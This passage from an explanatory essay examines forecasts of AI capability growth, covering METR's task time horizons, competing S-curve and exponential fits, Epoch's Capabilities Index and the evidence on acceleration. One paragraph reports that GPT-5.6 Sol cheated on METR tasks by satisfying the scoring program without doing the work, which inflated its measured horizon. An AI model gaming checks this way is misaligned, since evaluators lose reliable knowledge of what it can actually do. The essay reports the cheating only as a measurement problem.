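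Their turning point is 6 June 2025. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 109 minutes in July. These figures put the curve at a little over 100 minutes in early June and its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, had already scored 289 minutes on the same tasks. This alone doesn't refute the curve, because METR's 95% interval for the model started at 110 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview is a much bigger problem for the curve, because its 16 hours (960 minutes) are almost five times the ceiling. METR measured it on the new tasks, but those tasks didn't raise any retested model's score by more than 55%. Dividing 960 by 1.55 still leaves about 620 minutes, three times the ceiling. METR added this model to its chart three months after the date on the S-curve paper.

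The S-curve looked better than METR's exponential partly because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for the exponential, but measuring error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models. Missing a 170-minute horizon by a tenth counts for far more than predicting three minutes for GPT-2 instead of two seconds. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally in 2019 and 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they present the curve to show how fragile such forecasts are, not as a forecast of their own.

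METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the general reason to distrust such ceilings. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This doesn't show that there is no ceiling, because even if there were one, an exponential would fit the same points just as well until growth slowed.

### Four curves that fit equally well

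Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the data from METR's January update. Moss fitted four versions of the model, in which ability follows a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. A straight line on this scale means that horizons grow exponentially. The differences in how well the four versions predicted results left out of the fit were too small to choose between them.

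| Path of ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | |

The straight line and the quadratic differ more the further they are extrapolated. For a horizon of 125 years, which some forecasts of automated programming use as a threshold, the straight line gives July 2032 and the quadratic gives December 2029. Moss considers even these intervals too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

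A respondent from METR's side pointed out that the January data leave out the earliest models, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record. When Moss added the older models, the four curves came out even closer together, but none followed the record well around 2024, where the trend bends upward. A single smooth curve may be the wrong description of a series whose methods changed.

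METR's thousands of test runs don't settle the question, because they mostly provide information about individual models. Even about those models, they provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian found that one model's repeated attempts at one task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A fifth attempt usually repeats the result of the first four. How well the shape of the trend can be estimated depends on the number of leading models, and there are fewer than 20.

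The length of a horizon can be even harder to estimate than its growth rate. For one recent model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's method gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Moss's model gave 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about five minutes for tasks picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate. METR's side disputed the five-minute figure, and one suggested cause is that Moss didn't separate measured human times from rough estimates. Such a disagreement doesn't affect the doubling time if it changes every model's horizon by the same factor.

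### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The LessWrong critique of METR's chart claimed that models without reasoning training stalled around 2023 and that reasoning models then kept the line rising. METR's values on its original tasks support part of this claim.

| Period | Leading models | Horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 5.4 to 9.2 minutes | About 550 days |
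| May to October 2024 | GPT-4o to the second Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2 to 28 minutes | About 100 days |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 28 to 138 minutes | About 125 days |

Growth appears to have stalled in the first period. But a reader replying to the critique pointed out that the growth in the second period came from models without reasoning training. That growth was as fast as the growth that followed, and it had begun by June 2024, when the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, three months before OpenAI's first reasoning model. These rates are rough because each depends on two models and the intervals are wide. GPT-4's interval runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes, and GPT-4o's from about 4 to 18.

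All the horizons in the first two rows also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with human time. In that range, a small improvement in success rate can greatly lengthen the horizon. In an exaggerated case where every task between 2 and 30 minutes was equally hard, a model that solved 48% of them would have a 50% horizon of at most 2 minutes, while one that solved 52% would have a horizon of at least 30 minutes, which is at least fifteen times as long.

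Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that these models did improve, even though the flat stretch means that tripling from 9 to 28 minutes might have required very little improvement. Their method also gives each AI system an ability score based on all the tasks, including those outside the flat stretch. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method assumes a steady rise in difficulty and can't follow the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like ability scores. On that reading, the rise from 9 to 28 minutes reflects better results across the whole set of tasks.

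The data therefore support at most a slow year from early 2023, followed by faster progress that began before the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning training may well have sustained the faster pace, but the horizons alone can't show this because developers were changing many other things at the same time.

The flat stretch is one case of a wider problem, which Lewis (2026) describes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Claims that AI capability is growing exponentially or stalling require a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI provides one. This is a good objection to claims about capability in general, but a weaker one to forecasts of the horizon itself. METR could use suitable tasks to check whether "models will complete 167-hour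 tasks half the time by 2028", even if an extra hour doesn't always mean the same amount of improvement.

### Above 16 hours

METR lacked such tasks for most of 2026. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The strongest models solved nearly every task, so their horizons depended on a few long ones, most of which had estimated rather than measured human times. Those estimates can be far off. In a reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR recalled being told that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

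Cheating by models made the problem worse. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol gives horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. A model can cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or two and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

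Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new test includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did it less well than people.

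Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks with answers that a program can check, and METR's older tasks all had answers of this kind. An exponential trend on those tasks may continue for years without showing how fast models are improving at choosing a research direction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the gap is already visible in practice. OpenAI's published horizons for real research tasks inside the company, measured at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about current abilities and future growth. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence about future growth, and weaker than the evidence for METR's trend. The claim about current abilities is better supported, since METR itself warns that its tasks are tidier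 than real work and that models do worse on messy ones.

### Linking benchmarks into one index

A fixed set of tasks is useless for measuring progress once models solve nearly all of it. The research group Epoch AI gets around this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian explain that it relies on item-response theory, the same family of methods they use. In the simplest version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

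σ(C - D)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ converts the difference into a share between 0 and 1, as in the planning study.

Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks to each other. Suppose, using invented scores, that two tests separate strong and weak models equally sharply. An old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one, which puts it two units above the first and two units below the second. The hard test is therefore four units harder. If the latest model scores 50% on the hard test, it is four units above the old model, even though the two have never answered the same question. Without the middle model, the other two could not be placed on one scale.

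Deep Blue has no such link because it has no test results in common with any language model. Adding chess to the index would create a link, since language models can play, but a chess engine would then have a nearly perfect result on one benchmark and no result on the others. Stockfish would rank above every language model if only chess counted, and below nearly all of them if the missing tests counted as failures. The index is built on the assumption that one number describes each system reasonably well, which is false for a chess engine.

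Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best language-model score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. Two different measures therefore suggest that progress sped up in the same year, though they aren't fully independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A fourth test, WeirdML V2, shows none. It tests models without external tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change of pace reliably.

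In November 2026, METR reported a second acceleration, this time at Anthropic alone, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index. METR's main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

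Whether a chart shows this acceleration depends partly on which models it includes. For public models from all companies, Epoch's September 2026 update still shows a steady gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept growing at the same rate. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

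That evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, part of the 1.9 comes from the choice of baseline. Choosing where to start METR's own trend raises the same problem.

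### One long exponential or a stack of S-curves

Ge and colleagues propose a second model that doesn't depend on the failed ceiling. It treats ordinary language-model training and reasoning training as two technologies whose effects multiply:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

Each technology follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning. In the fit, the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve reaches its own in June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

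They also prove that when the gains from more technologies multiply, a fixed stock of technologies gives a line that bends downward on a logarithmic chart. For example, if three technologies each double performance every year while they are young, together they raise it eightfold a year. After the first levels off, performance grows fourfold a year, then twofold after the second, and it stops growing after the third. To keep the line straight, a new technology has to enter its steep phase about as often as an old one leaves it.

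Ray Kurzweil argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that when one technology approaches its limits, another usually takes over and progress continues. His main example is computing, which went from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept growing exponentially. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimates that computing performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand.

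This precedent shows that growth can outlast the technology that started it. It is weaker support for a constant rate, because Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, after which progress was much faster. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low. Computing is also a famous example because its growth continued, while technologies that levelled off for good rarely become famous examples.

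Go fits the argument surprisingly well, since AlphaGo brought Go programs back to roughly the level they would have reached at their pre-2011 rate of improvement. But nobody could have predicted from the ratings that a successor was coming, and programs improved several times faster after AlphaGo than before it.

Language models have had at most one change of method on this scale, from larger base models to reasoning training, and the growth rate in METR's data about doubled around that time. Computing went through several such changes over a century. A single change, with different rates before and after it, can't establish that the pace stays the same when methods change. Ge and colleagues therefore describe METR's extrapolation as an implicit prediction that breakthroughs will keep coming. They consider this reasonable given the past decade but not guaranteed, and they leave it to people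 who know the field to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

METR's investigation at Anthropic is some evidence about how soon successors to current methods could arrive. They could arrive sooner than before if AI systems now speed up the research that produces new methods. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and says it isn't confident in this conclusion.

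Data from late 2026 onward can begin to test the two-technology model, because the model diverges from METR's exponential only in July 2026. METR's November results count against an early plateau on tasks that a program can check. They can't rule out a later plateau, because the model would still fit most of the existing data if its second turning point came a year later.
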